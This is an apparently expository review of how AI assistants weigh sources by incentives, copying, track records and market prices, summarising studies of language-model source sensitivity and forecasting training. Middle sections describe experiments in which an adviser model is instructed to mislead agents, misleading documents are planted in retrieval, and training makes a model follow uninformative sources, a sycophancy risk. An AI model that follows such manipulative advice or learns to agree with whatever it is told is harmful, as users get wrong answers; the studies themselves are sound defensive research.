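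In this case the assistant could notice the problem, because the errors around the average would be about $32 million instead of $10 million. It could then use what it knows about the incentives to sort the claims. Knowing the incentives would also help if the stakes had changed since the campaign built its record, because a source's slant grows with its interest in persuading.

### Sources that repeat one another

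So far the three sources' errors have been independent. Suppose instead that three news sites repeat the insurer's $55 million without saying where it came from. An assistant that treats them as new, unslanted sources with errors of $10 million will raise its estimate from $44 million to $51 million. It counts one claim four times, and it subtracts the slant only once because the copies hide the insurer's motive.

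Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If *k* sources are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

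A shared motive has the same effect as copying. Suppose ten groups want the flood wall, and all have the same unknown slant but make their ordinary errors independently. The slant accounts for 900 of each group's total variance of 1,000, so the correlation between any two groups' errors is 0.9, and the ten groups together provide only as much information as 1.1 independent groups. If all ten agree, an assistant should change its estimate only slightly more than it would for one.

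Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many of the matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

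They also showed language models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of these claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three, though that difference could be chance. When a note said that all three reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini accepted none of the claims, but the note had no effect on Llama 3.2. All the models tested are now old, but the results show that a warning about copying may not be enough.

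Telling a model to count each source once can also be a mistake. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave newer models three reports from each of two sources, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. Three reports from one source are worth one report if they are copies, three if their errors are independent, and about 1.7 or 1.3 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3 or 0.6. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction to count each source once. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly and their answers got worse. But the prompts included how closely the reports depended on each other, and web pages don't provide that information.

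An assistant therefore has to work out the dependence for itself. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) suggests asking where each source's support for a claim ultimately comes from, such as an interview, a dataset or an experiment. Two articles that summarise the same dataset share one origin. If the articles don't give their origins, shared mistakes are a useful clue. *Data Fusion* (2015) notes that independent sources will often agree on a true value but rarely on the same false one. Shared mistakes could help identify rewritten copies, because a rewrite that changes every sentence may still repeat a wrong date. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used found none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

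### Markets where wealthy traders count for more

A market price already weights traders' beliefs, because traders who bet more move it further. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out these weights for traders who follow the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens sells for 50 cents. A Kelly bettor who believes the event has an 80% chance of happening bets 60% of her money on it. If everyone bets this way, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth.

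Suppose one trader has 80% of the money and believes an event has a 50% chance of happening. Two others have 10% each and believe the chance is 80% and 90%. The price is 57 cents, although the plain average of their beliefs is 73%. If the event happens, the rich trader's share of the money falls to 70%. If the three then held the same beliefs about another question, its price would be 61 cents.

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that each trader's share of the money changes exactly as Bayes' theorem would update the probability that this trader is the one to believe. So the market weights traders by their track records without anyone having to calculate the weights. But this works only for money that traders won in the market, not for wealth they brought with them.

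Trading in real prediction markets is very unequal. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the largest 1% of wallets, or trading accounts, made 79.2% of trades by value. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that traders with more than 5,000 trades made 79% of the volume in data Kalshi supplied from the month before the 2024 presidential election.

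This inequality doesn't seem to have biased Kalshi's prices. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, and they had the lowest returns. Among those with more than 100 trades, who made 93% of the volume, there was no link between the politics of a trader's home area and the candidate they backed, which suggests that they were trying to make money, not to support a candidate. Kalshi's prices were also more accurate than the main poll-based forecasts of the presidential race, but this is weaker evidence than the trading patterns because it rests on a single election.

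One very rich trader could still have other aims. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence that prices are accurate comes from markets with strict limits on each trader's position. It argues that without such limits, well-funded traders may be able to hold a price away from the evidence for some time. An assistant should therefore give a price less weight when one or two accounts hold much of the contract, unless those accounts have a record of winning.

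### Questions that never resolve

Suppose the user asks whether the town *should* build the wall or pay people to move away from the river. The damage estimates are relevant, but no future event will show that one answer was right, so no one can have a track record on the question or a measurable slant. Averaging people's answers with inverse-variance weights would make no sense.

A family that would lose its home has a strong interest in persuading the town. That is a reason to check what the family says about flood levels, but also to listen to what it wants, because the town has to consider the family's loss in its decision. An assistant can weight sources on the factual parts of the question, such as the damage, the cost of the wall and the number of homes at risk. On the rest, it can only describe who would gain and who would lose.

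### Three policies for an assistant

One option is a fixed ranking of source types, for example with markets and insurers near the top and campaigners near the bottom. A ranking is quick to apply, and critics can read it and object to it. It treats campaigners on both sides of an issue alike, and a web page can't raise its rank by claiming to be unbiased. It also relies on averages over many sources, which are easier to estimate than the slant of a single source.

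But a ranking ignores most of what we know about a particular source. In the flood example, suppose a ranking gives the hydrologist and insurer a weight of 1 and the campaign 0.1. The estimate is $49 million, because a ranking doesn't subtract the insurer's slant, and finding the campaign's record doesn't change it. The right order also depends on the question. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, explain that randomised trials usually have less internal bias than observational studies, but their patients and treatments often differ from those in ordinary practice. So neither type is always better evidence about what will happen there.

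Judging each case separately can take all of this into account. Of the three policies, only this one could have let the assistant correct the insurer's estimate, use the campaign's 20 past estimates and notice that three news sites were copying. But every number in the formula is then a judgement that users can't easily check. The assistant put its uncertainty about the campaign's slant at $30 million. If it had used $5 million, its estimate would have been $53 million, and if it had used $100 million, its estimate would have been $43 million. Too much suspicion does little harm here because there are two other good sources, but it would do more if the campaign were the only group that had studied the river.

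Medical statisticians have tried to combine these two approaches. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) starts with data on the average bias in trials with particular flaws and combines it with experts' opinions of the individual trial. An assistant could similarly start with the average slant of insurers or campaigners and adjust that estimate as it learns about the particular insurer or campaigner. This seems better than either approach alone, though it needs data on average slants, and little of that data exists outside medicine.

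The remaining policy is to tell the user what each source stands to gain and let them choose the weights. The user may know the hydrologist, or have good reasons the assistant can't see to trust the campaign. Users who choose for themselves will also make different mistakes from one another, whereas if an assistant chooses the weights and misjudges insurers, millions of people get the same wrong answer.

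But most users ask an assistant because they don't want to do this work, and they may not do it well. Doctors in the experiment on drug trials discounted company-funded trials about equally whether the trials were rigorous or sloppy. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people play a game of guessing a rectangle's size and position from other players' clues, and found limits to how well they reasoned about clues that were random or deliberately misleading. The policy isn't neutral either, because the assistant still chooses which incentives to mention. A user who reads that the insurer profits from high premiums, but not that the campaign's donors build flood walls, will trust the campaign too much.

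For factual questions, an assistant should probably start from the average for the type of source, adjust it for the particular source, and show the user the weights when they matter. In the flood example, it could answer "about $44 million" and add that trusting the campaign as much as the other two would raise the figure to $55 million. The user can ignore the disagreement if the town would make the same decision at either figure. But if the wall is worth building only above $50 million, the user needs to know that the answer depends on how far to trust a group that wants the wall.

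## How far language models respond to incentives and reliability

An assistant can weight sources by their incentives only if its answers depend on facts about those sources. Researchers test this by changing one fact about a source and nothing else, then measuring how far a model's answer moves. This shift is the fact's *cue influence*. Researchers have mostly changed what the source gains if people believe it, how often it has been right before, or its status, such as whether it is a government agency or a private person.

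The distinction between these matters because a model could follow track records closely and still ignore motives. Of the three, researchers have carefully tested only track records on models from late 2026. The most careful tests of incentives used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer tests are harder to interpret.

### A bonus in a short scenario

Wu and colleagues published three experiments on motives in October 2025. In the first, a player estimates how many more blue circles than yellow ones a hard picture contains, then sees a number from a partner who had an easier picture with the same answer. The number is either the partner's advice or the partner's own answer, which the player has secretly seen. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved further towards the secretly seen answer than towards the advice. The models also moved further when the two players shared the reward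 than when they competed for it. But the models were easier to influence when they wrote out their reasoning first, moving more than 60% of the way to the partner's number in three cases out of four, while people moved about 35%.

The second experiment uses the credit-card scenario, with its four kinds of adviser and four sizes of referral bonus, and similar scenarios about property and medicine. Each model rated how good the option was, how much it trusted each adviser and how much each bonus was worth to the adviser. Wu and colleagues put the last two ratings into Oktar's formula and compared the result with the model's rating of the option.

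The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for the four larger models that answered without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o. It was about 0.7 for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, 0.33 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and between 0.29 and 0.61 for three small models. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was deciding for itself and −0.14 when it was advising a user, which is an assistant's usual job. Most current assistants reason before they answer, so the test should be repeated on newer models. The test may have been unfair to the reasoning models, because the researchers capped answers at 750 tokens, which could have cut some of the reasoning short.

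These correlations measure whether a model is consistent with its own ratings, so a model that rated a swindler as trustworthy and then believed him would score well. Each model also judged all 16 combinations of adviser and bonus in one conversation, where little else changed between questions, which makes the bonus hard to overlook.

### Real advertisements

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B how good each product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how trustworthy the channel was, with each question in a separate conversation. The correlation with Oktar's formula now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

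A low correlation means that the models' opinion of a product had little to do with their opinion of the channel that promoted it. That would also be true of a model that distrusted every advertisement equally, so the result doesn't show that the models believed the advertisements. All 300 segments were paid promotions, so motives probably varied less than they do between a $0 bonus and a $1,000 one. The models also couldn't compare one segment with another. The drop in correlation from about 0.85 to about 0.05 therefore exaggerates how much worse models are outside the laboratory, though they probably are somewhat worse.

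The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to its intentions and incentives. The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and in eight of them the rise was statistically significant. The highest correlation was 0.31, still far below the results for the short scenarios.

Correlations were also higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that extra material distracts the models. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Six of its 24 correlations are zero apart from rounding error, which suggests the fitted formula sometimes gave almost the same prediction for every advertisement.

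### Newer tests of motive

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, respond to conflicts of interest. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a start-up keeps, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers scored how closely the estimate followed one source, an analyst. A score of 0 means the estimate matched the average of the other sources, and 1 means it matched the analyst.

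In some versions of the chat, a source's message ended with a line hinting at a conflict of interest. These lines changed the score by only 0.018 on average, in the analyst's favour. Adding a description of a sound method with valid statistics raised the score by 0.445 when the analyst was alone in disagreeing.

The lines varied in how clearly they showed a conflict of interest. An advertising agency that reported good results had also proposed doubling its fee because of them, which is a clear conflict. An analyst at an investment firm mentioned having built the model when first bringing in the start-up, and the reader has to infer that the analyst wants the deal to succeed. In a chat about an epidemic, the supposed conflict was that the epidemiologist's model had predicted the spring surge two weeks before the state's surveillance caught it, which is a good track record and a reason to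 follow the epidemiologist. An average over such lines could hide a sensible response to the clear conflicts. The result is therefore decent evidence that a passing hint has little influence, but little evidence of how these models would treat a plainly stated bonus.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with an adviser whose motive was hidden. The models worked as agents on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that spread viruses, choosing the best of several sale listings when one was a scam, and choosing which of four proposed changes would fix a security flaw in code. GPT-5 advised the agent at each step. It had the right answer and was instructed either to help the agent or to mislead it.

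Without advice, the six models succeeded about 70% of the time. Misleading advice cut this by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 points on the website tasks when the advice was misleading, but by only 10 on the code tasks. The figures for single models are rough because there were four website tasks and ten of each other kind, but every model did much worse on average with misleading advice.

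The agents had no information about the adviser's motive beyond the advice itself, but that seems to have been enough to infer it. When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the value of each suggestion from −1 to 1, every model's average was below zero for the misleading suggestions and above zero for the helpful ones. The researchers then wrote a program that collects these ratings, estimates whether the adviser is helping, and follows the advice only if that seems better than letting the agent decide alone. With this program, the agents performed as well as usual when the advice was misleading and kept most of the benefit when it was helpful.

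### Real news sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The researchers first asked a model for a figure, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. They then told it that a particular news site gave a different figure and asked it to answer again. They used 132 real sites and scored each with a composite of published reliability ratings.

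How much a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. These correlations may be low partly because the answers come in different units, so a large change on one question can be a small one on another. But comparing sites within the same question avoids this problem and gives almost the same result. Models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites 51% or 52% of the time.

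The site's figure was the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, regardless of the site. Good sites were therefore wrong as often as bad ones, so giving more weight to reliable sites would not have made a model more accurate in this experiment. A careful reader might also suspect that a good newspaper had been misquoted if its figure seemed wrong by a factor of three. To check this, Ashkinaze and colleagues told two of the smaller models that a web search had confirmed the site's claim, and the results were similar.

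When a prompt asked the models to rate a site before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they had some information about the sites. The size of their changes then had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published scores. If a model had applied its ratings perfectly, its changes would have had a correlation of about 0.41 with the published scores. So most of the failure came from not using the ratings, though the ratings weren't very good either. Even the 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their ratings, because a model might rate a site higher when it already finds the claim plausible.

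Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true claims and away from false ones, but no better at favouring reliable sites. Of the 13 models, GPT-5 had the best score on truth but an ordinary score on reliability. The models responded more to reliability under another prompt, with instructions to combine their first answer with the new claim in proportion to the source's reliability. But they also abandoned correct answers more often, because they changed their answers more in general.

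The researchers also surveyed 299 American users of language models. Most agreed that a model should change its answer more in response to a more reliable source, and said they would trust and use it less if it didn't.

### Knowing which source is better

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) has the clearest results on current models. The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree, for example about where an object is or who got a job. In the main test, one source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim it would support. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

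If there are two possible answers and the sources err independently, the odds favour the better source by 7 to 1:

(7/8 × 1/2) / (1/8 × 1/2) = 7

Nothing else in the scenario favoured either source, so the best policy is always to choose the claim from the source with the better record. A model that follows this policy changes its choice every time the records are swapped, an effect of 100 percentage points.

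| Model | Named the better source | Change in choices after swapping records | Change in choices when reports had separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

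All six models could identify the better source, but they ranged from always using this information to never using it. GPT-5.4 did use some of the evidence. It responded strongly to whether reports came from separate original records or all went back to the same one, which also matters because copies add no new evidence. GPT-6 Sol hardly responded to this difference in the same test, but its choices moved by 42 points in another test of separate origins. How much a model uses one fact evidently depends on what else is in the prompt.

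A model that always chooses the better source scores 100, whether it is 51% or 99% confident in that source. The test therefore shows that the record decided GPT-6 Sol's choices, but not whether the model gave the record the right weight. An assistant needs the right weight when it has to state a probability or estimate the damage from a flood.

The scenarios also give each source's record in numbers, which web pages rarely do, and they don't specify how far a record applies to a different subject. *Drugs.com* is a better guide to medicines than to films, as Ashkinaze and colleagues point out. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) takes up this problem by giving fictional informants a record of accuracy and then pairing natural and spiritual explanations of the same event. A model that relied less on the record for the spiritual explanation wouldn't necessarily be wrong, because a good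 record on ordinary facts may not extend to claims about spirits.

### Prompts that make models use a record

Zhang and colleagues tried to close the gap in three Qwen models by adding text to the prompt. One addition restated the facts about each source, another arranged the same facts in a ledger, and a third combined the ledger with a general rule for weighing evidence. For comparison, they also added irrelevant text about as long as the ledger.

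| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 1 point | 1 point | 5 points |
| Facts restated | under 1 point | 26 points | 14 points |
| Facts in a ledger | under 1 point | 25 points | 18 points |
| Ledger and rule | under 1 point | 64 points | 65 points |

The figures are again the change in choices after swapping the sources' records. Restating the facts helped the two larger models, although it gave them no new information. Arranging the facts in a ledger added little, and the rule added the most. Because the rule was an instruction on how to use evidence, the last row partly measures whether the models follow instructions. The result is still useful to a company that runs an assistant, because the company can put such a rule in every prompt. But nobody has shown that the rule would work on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it did nothing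 for the smallest Qwen model.

Adding irrelevant text also had an effect, cutting the influence of report order on Qwen3.5-27B's choices from 42 points to 16. Researchers who test a new prompt without comparing it with irrelevant text could easily credit the prompt's content with an effect that any added text would have had.

### Institutions and popular sources

When a model has no record of a source's accuracy, it may rely on the source's status. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they added a source to each table. The sources were fictional too, so the models couldn't have any information about their accuracy.

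Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All of them favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, which fits the preference for popular news sites in the previous study. Academic titles made only a slight difference. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the ranking.

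Some of this is reasonable, because the agency was often one that would know the answer, such as a civil registry for facts about a person, and the models may have been responding to its competence. But the ranking would be the same if the agency had a reason to mislead, as did the finance ministries whose budget forecasts were too optimistic. The models tested are also old, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families.

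Pradhan and Goley found that the rank of the person asking for an estimate had almost no effect on newer models. In their chats, that person was either a senior figure on the way to an important meeting or a colleague of equal rank, and the difference changed no model's score by more than 0.013.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when resolving a disagreement. A developer who wants to know how an assistant weights sources therefore can't rely on its answer alone.

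### Statistics that cannot be right

A source that wants to persuade a model may do best by sounding scientific. In Pradhan and Goley's chats, the analyst sometimes gave an impossible statistic. For example, the analyst estimated from 2,400 accounts that a start-up kept 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. With that many accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%.

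When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six found the error at least 95% of the time. In the chat, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning questioned the interval in only 15% of runs, and in 65% of those runs the model endorsed the analyst anyway. Across all the chats, adding impossible statistics to a sound method raised the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones. (Some of the errors were much harder to spot than this one, and models often missed those even in a review.)

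The researchers then gave the models a checklist that named the errors to look for, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. They conclude that this produced general scepticism and didn't help the models tell good statistics from bad ones. Their figures look more encouraging than that. These are the analyst's scores, where 1 means that the model adopted the analyst's number:

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
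|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened for every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5. Pradhan and Goley are right that the checklist also made the two larger Claude models and, slightly, GPT-5.4 rely less on valid statistics. Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 relied more on the impossible statistics than before. Developers also can't write a checklist for every error in advance. But the models could use their knowledge when the prompt specified where to apply it.

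### Using a market price

Forecasting gives a more practical test, because researchers can score the model's answer once the outcome is known. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast separately, and another copy investigates their disagreements. They tested it on 76 prediction-market questions from the ForecastBench test.

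The market price alone had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The best earlier system on the full test received the same price but scored 0.109 on these questions, so it would have done better by repeating the price. Another earlier system matched the price's score of 0.096 but did worse on the other questions. The new system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it.

Searching for news made much of the difference. The score of a model that couldn't search improved from 0.116 to 0.103 when it was given the market price, but its adjustments still made the forecast less accurate than the price alone. A forecaster who knows less than the traders should mostly stay close to the price, and these weaker systems moved too far from it.

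Seventy-six questions are a small sample, and the researchers estimate that 1.65% of search results revealed information about later events. On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about 322 market questions, the new system without the market price scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. Combining the two forecasts beat the market there too, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect.

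It's less clear that the system chose a good weight for the price. The Brier score of a plain average of two forecasts is the average of their scores, minus a quarter of the average squared gap between them. Averaging the system's own forecast with the price would therefore also have scored 0.075 if the two typically differed by about 25 percentage points:

(0.085 + 0.096)/2 − 0.25²/4 = 0.075

These results also don't show that a model gives a price more weight because traders can lose money. ForecastBench takes questions from Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, and only Polymarket runs mainly on real money. Researchers could attribute the same probability to each platform in turn and see whether the model's forecast changes.

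## How to train a model to weigh incentives and test the result

Developers can already make a model rely more on accurate sources. But most of their methods reward accuracy or favour certain types of source, so a model could do well under them without considering what an author stands to gain.

### Ranking pages by type of source

The easiest method adjusts the search ranking before the model reads any sources. An assistant's search tool often ranks pages by how closely their text matches the query. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies this similarity by a weight for the type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.80 then scores 0.40 and ranks below a journal article with a similarity of 0.50,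 which scores 0.475.

The researchers tested these weights on 120 health documents and ten queries. The share of relevant pages in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. But they defined relevance by topic, so the improvement may only mean that the relevant pages in this collection tended to come from highly weighted types. The weights did little against ten misleading documents the researchers had planted. The share of these documents in the top five fell from 32% to 28% overall, and it rose for two of the ten queries. The planted documents were also labeled honestly, and a misleading page falsely labeled as peer-reviewed would get the higher weight.

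This method changes which pages the model sees but doesn't train the model. The weights also don't depend on incentives, since a drug trial gets 0.95 whether or not the drug's maker paid for it. A developer could add a second multiplier for motive, but it would only move pages up or down the list. It couldn't correct for a known slant, and it might give a company's admission of a fault a low rank because the admission appeared on the company's blog.

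### Starting from the market price

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 a market price and told it to start from that price and adjust it using other evidence. The prices came from 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would mention a particular word in its next earnings call. A week before each call, the model read the transcript of the previous call and recent news.

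| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.199 |
| Model with the price but no instruction about it | 0.167 |
| Model told to revise the price | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised price | 0.139 |

When the model saw the price without instructions, its forecasts were much worse than the price itself. The instruction removed three quarters of that gap. Only the mixture beat the market, and only by 0.001. The scores imply that the model typically moved the price by about 12 percentage points. On that basis, the mixture's gain is only about one standard error, even if all the contracts were independent. (One of the paper's authors works at Kalshi, which benefits if its prices look accurate, but anyone can check prices and outcomes.)

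The model's revisions helped most when the market price was close to 50%. On 70 contracts, the price and the revised forecast were on opposite sides of 50%. The revised forecast was better on 22 of the 38 contracts priced between 50% and 70%, but on only one of the 14 priced higher. A developer could therefore give the price more weight when it is farther from 50%, although this sample is too small to set the weights.

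Kim and colleagues changed only the prompt, so GPT-5.1 learned nothing lasting. The prompt also doesn't teach the model why a price deserves trust, so a model that followed it would start from a contract's price whether the contract had three traders or thousands.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, a program scores each answer, and training changes the model to make the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the program only scores answers as right or wrong, the model loses nothing by guessing confidently. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward that includes a bounded proper scoring rule favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated.

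For forecasts, the program can use the Brier score directly. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model gives a probability, and after the event its reward is the negative of its squared error. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes has improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%. It also warns that models trained for too long may drift towards forecasts of 0% and 100%.

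Outcomes give a model noisy feedback on its forecasts. A model that gives a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is right, but whenever a six comes up, a model that said 100% gets a higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) tested how much this matters using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Some models learned from the correct answer, and others from a weighted coin flip that turned an answer of 60 into 100 with a probability of 60% and into 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first group got about 75% of problems right and the second about 65%. Models rewarded only for writing answers in the right format got about 67%, so the noisy feedback did no better than rewarding format alone.

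Levy's alternative was to reward models for matching the price of a heavily traded market. A price is much less noisy than an outcome. If an event has a 50% chance and the price is typically off by five points, we would have to see the event repeated 100 times to estimate its chance as precisely:

number of repeats = p(1 − p)/(error of the price)² = 0.25/0.05² = 100

Levy trained small Qwen models on Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded questions, with a summary of the news on each. Training cut the smallest model's distance from the market's probabilities, measured by cross-entropy, from 1.66 to 0.42. That model had 1.5 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored 0.62 with the same summaries. When Levy trained models on outcomes instead of market probabilities, they ended up answering 50% to every question. But Levy concedes in an October 2026 note that the training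 method had a flaw that harms calibration, which makes the comparison less fair to training on outcomes.

Levy's score measures agreement with the market, so it can't show that a model forecasts better than the market. A model trained on prices also learns the market's mistakes, such as prices in political markets that are too close to 50%.

Both kinds of reward teach accuracy, but a model will learn about incentives from them only if its training questions include sources with different motives and the outcomes show who was right. Bank analysts, who slanted their forecasts for companies that might hire them, provide this kind of data. A model trained on thousands of these forecasts, along with each analyst's possible employers and the companies' later earnings, could learn how large the slant was and when it changed direction.

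### Protecting agents from bad advice

Robinson and colleagues used a program to protect agents from misleading advisers, and also tried a simpler warning. Neither method involved training. The program keeps a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5 and rises or falls with the model's ratings of the adviser's suggestions (from −1 to 1). When the adviser's suggestion differs from the agent's choice, the program follows the adviser only if the trust score exceeds the agent's usual success rate without advice.

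Misleading advice had lowered the agents' success rate by 41 percentage points, and the program recovered 36 of them. But it also removed 17 of the 20 points that helpful advice had added, so agents kept much less of the benefit than a reader of the paper's summary would expect.

The update rule helps explain why. After a first suggestion with a positive rating *v*, trust becomes 0.5 + 0.25v². The agents succeeded about 70% of the time alone, so the program will follow a suggestion over the agent's own choice only if its rating is at least 0.89, but helpful suggestions averaged 0.54. Two of the three kinds of task involve a single decision, so the adviser has no chance to earn more trust.

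If every success counts equally, the program is worth using only when more than about 32% of advisers are misleading. The warning told the agent that a recommendation might be "helpful or manipulative" and to follow it only if it seemed correct. The warning recovered 18 points under misleading advice and lost 16 under helpful advice, so it is worth using only when more than about 46% of advisers are misleading.

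A developer could also add a general rule to its published guidelines for its models, such as to consider what an author gains if readers believe a claim, and train the models to follow it. But a rule only to "be careful" would probably have the same problem as the warning, because it doesn't specify how careful to be.

Small models may not follow such a rule. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds of that answer by at least 2 on average. An increase of 2 turns a 25% chance of choosing the answer into 71%. When the suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the increase was smaller but would still turn 25% into 34%. In a separate test, they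 put suggestions in a mock web page, where an explicit warning not to trust them weakened their effect but didn't remove it. Much larger models probably do better, as GPT-6 Sol did with track records.

### What a model may learn instead

Training can raise a model's score without teaching it what the developer intended. If the prompt includes a market price, the easiest way to get a good score is to repeat the price. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide important differences between forecasting systems, which matter when a system has to forecast something with no market. Two models might score equally well on Polymarket's questions even though one of them cannot estimate flood damage.

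One remedy is to hide the market price from the model and reward it for beating that price. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) scores agents this way, taking the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome and subtracting the logarithm of the probability the market gave it on the same date. An agent that matches the market scores zero, and one that gave the actual outcome 60% when the market gave it 50% scores log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18.

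A model may also learn to trust prestige. Outcome rewards favour whatever predicts accuracy, so if well-known institutions are usually right in the training data, the model can do well by trusting them. It would then go wrong when such an institution had a reason to mislead, as finance ministries do when they forecast their own budgets. Training examples can separate prestige from incentives if they show the same source, or equally famous sources, under different incentives.

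Rewarding a model for agreeing with its sources is worse. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on artificial questions with two sources, one informative and one uninformative. They then rewarded it for choosing the suggested answer, whichever source had suggested it. The model came to follow the uninformative source too, though it still followed the informative one more. A developer who checked only which source the model preferred would have thought the training had worked. People who rate assistants' answers often prefer agreement, so ordinary training may have a similar effect.

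Developers can also make a model too cynical. If every paid author in the training data is wrong, the model gets the highest reward by ignoring paid authors. It would then disregard most drug trials, including rigorous ones. The data should therefore contain paid authors who were right, authors whose pay depends on the reader doing well, and companies that admitted faults in their own products.

### Authors who advertise a bet

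If a model learns to trust authors who have money at stake, every author has a reason to claim a stake. Some will lie about having one, and others may place a real bet because it is cheap advertising.

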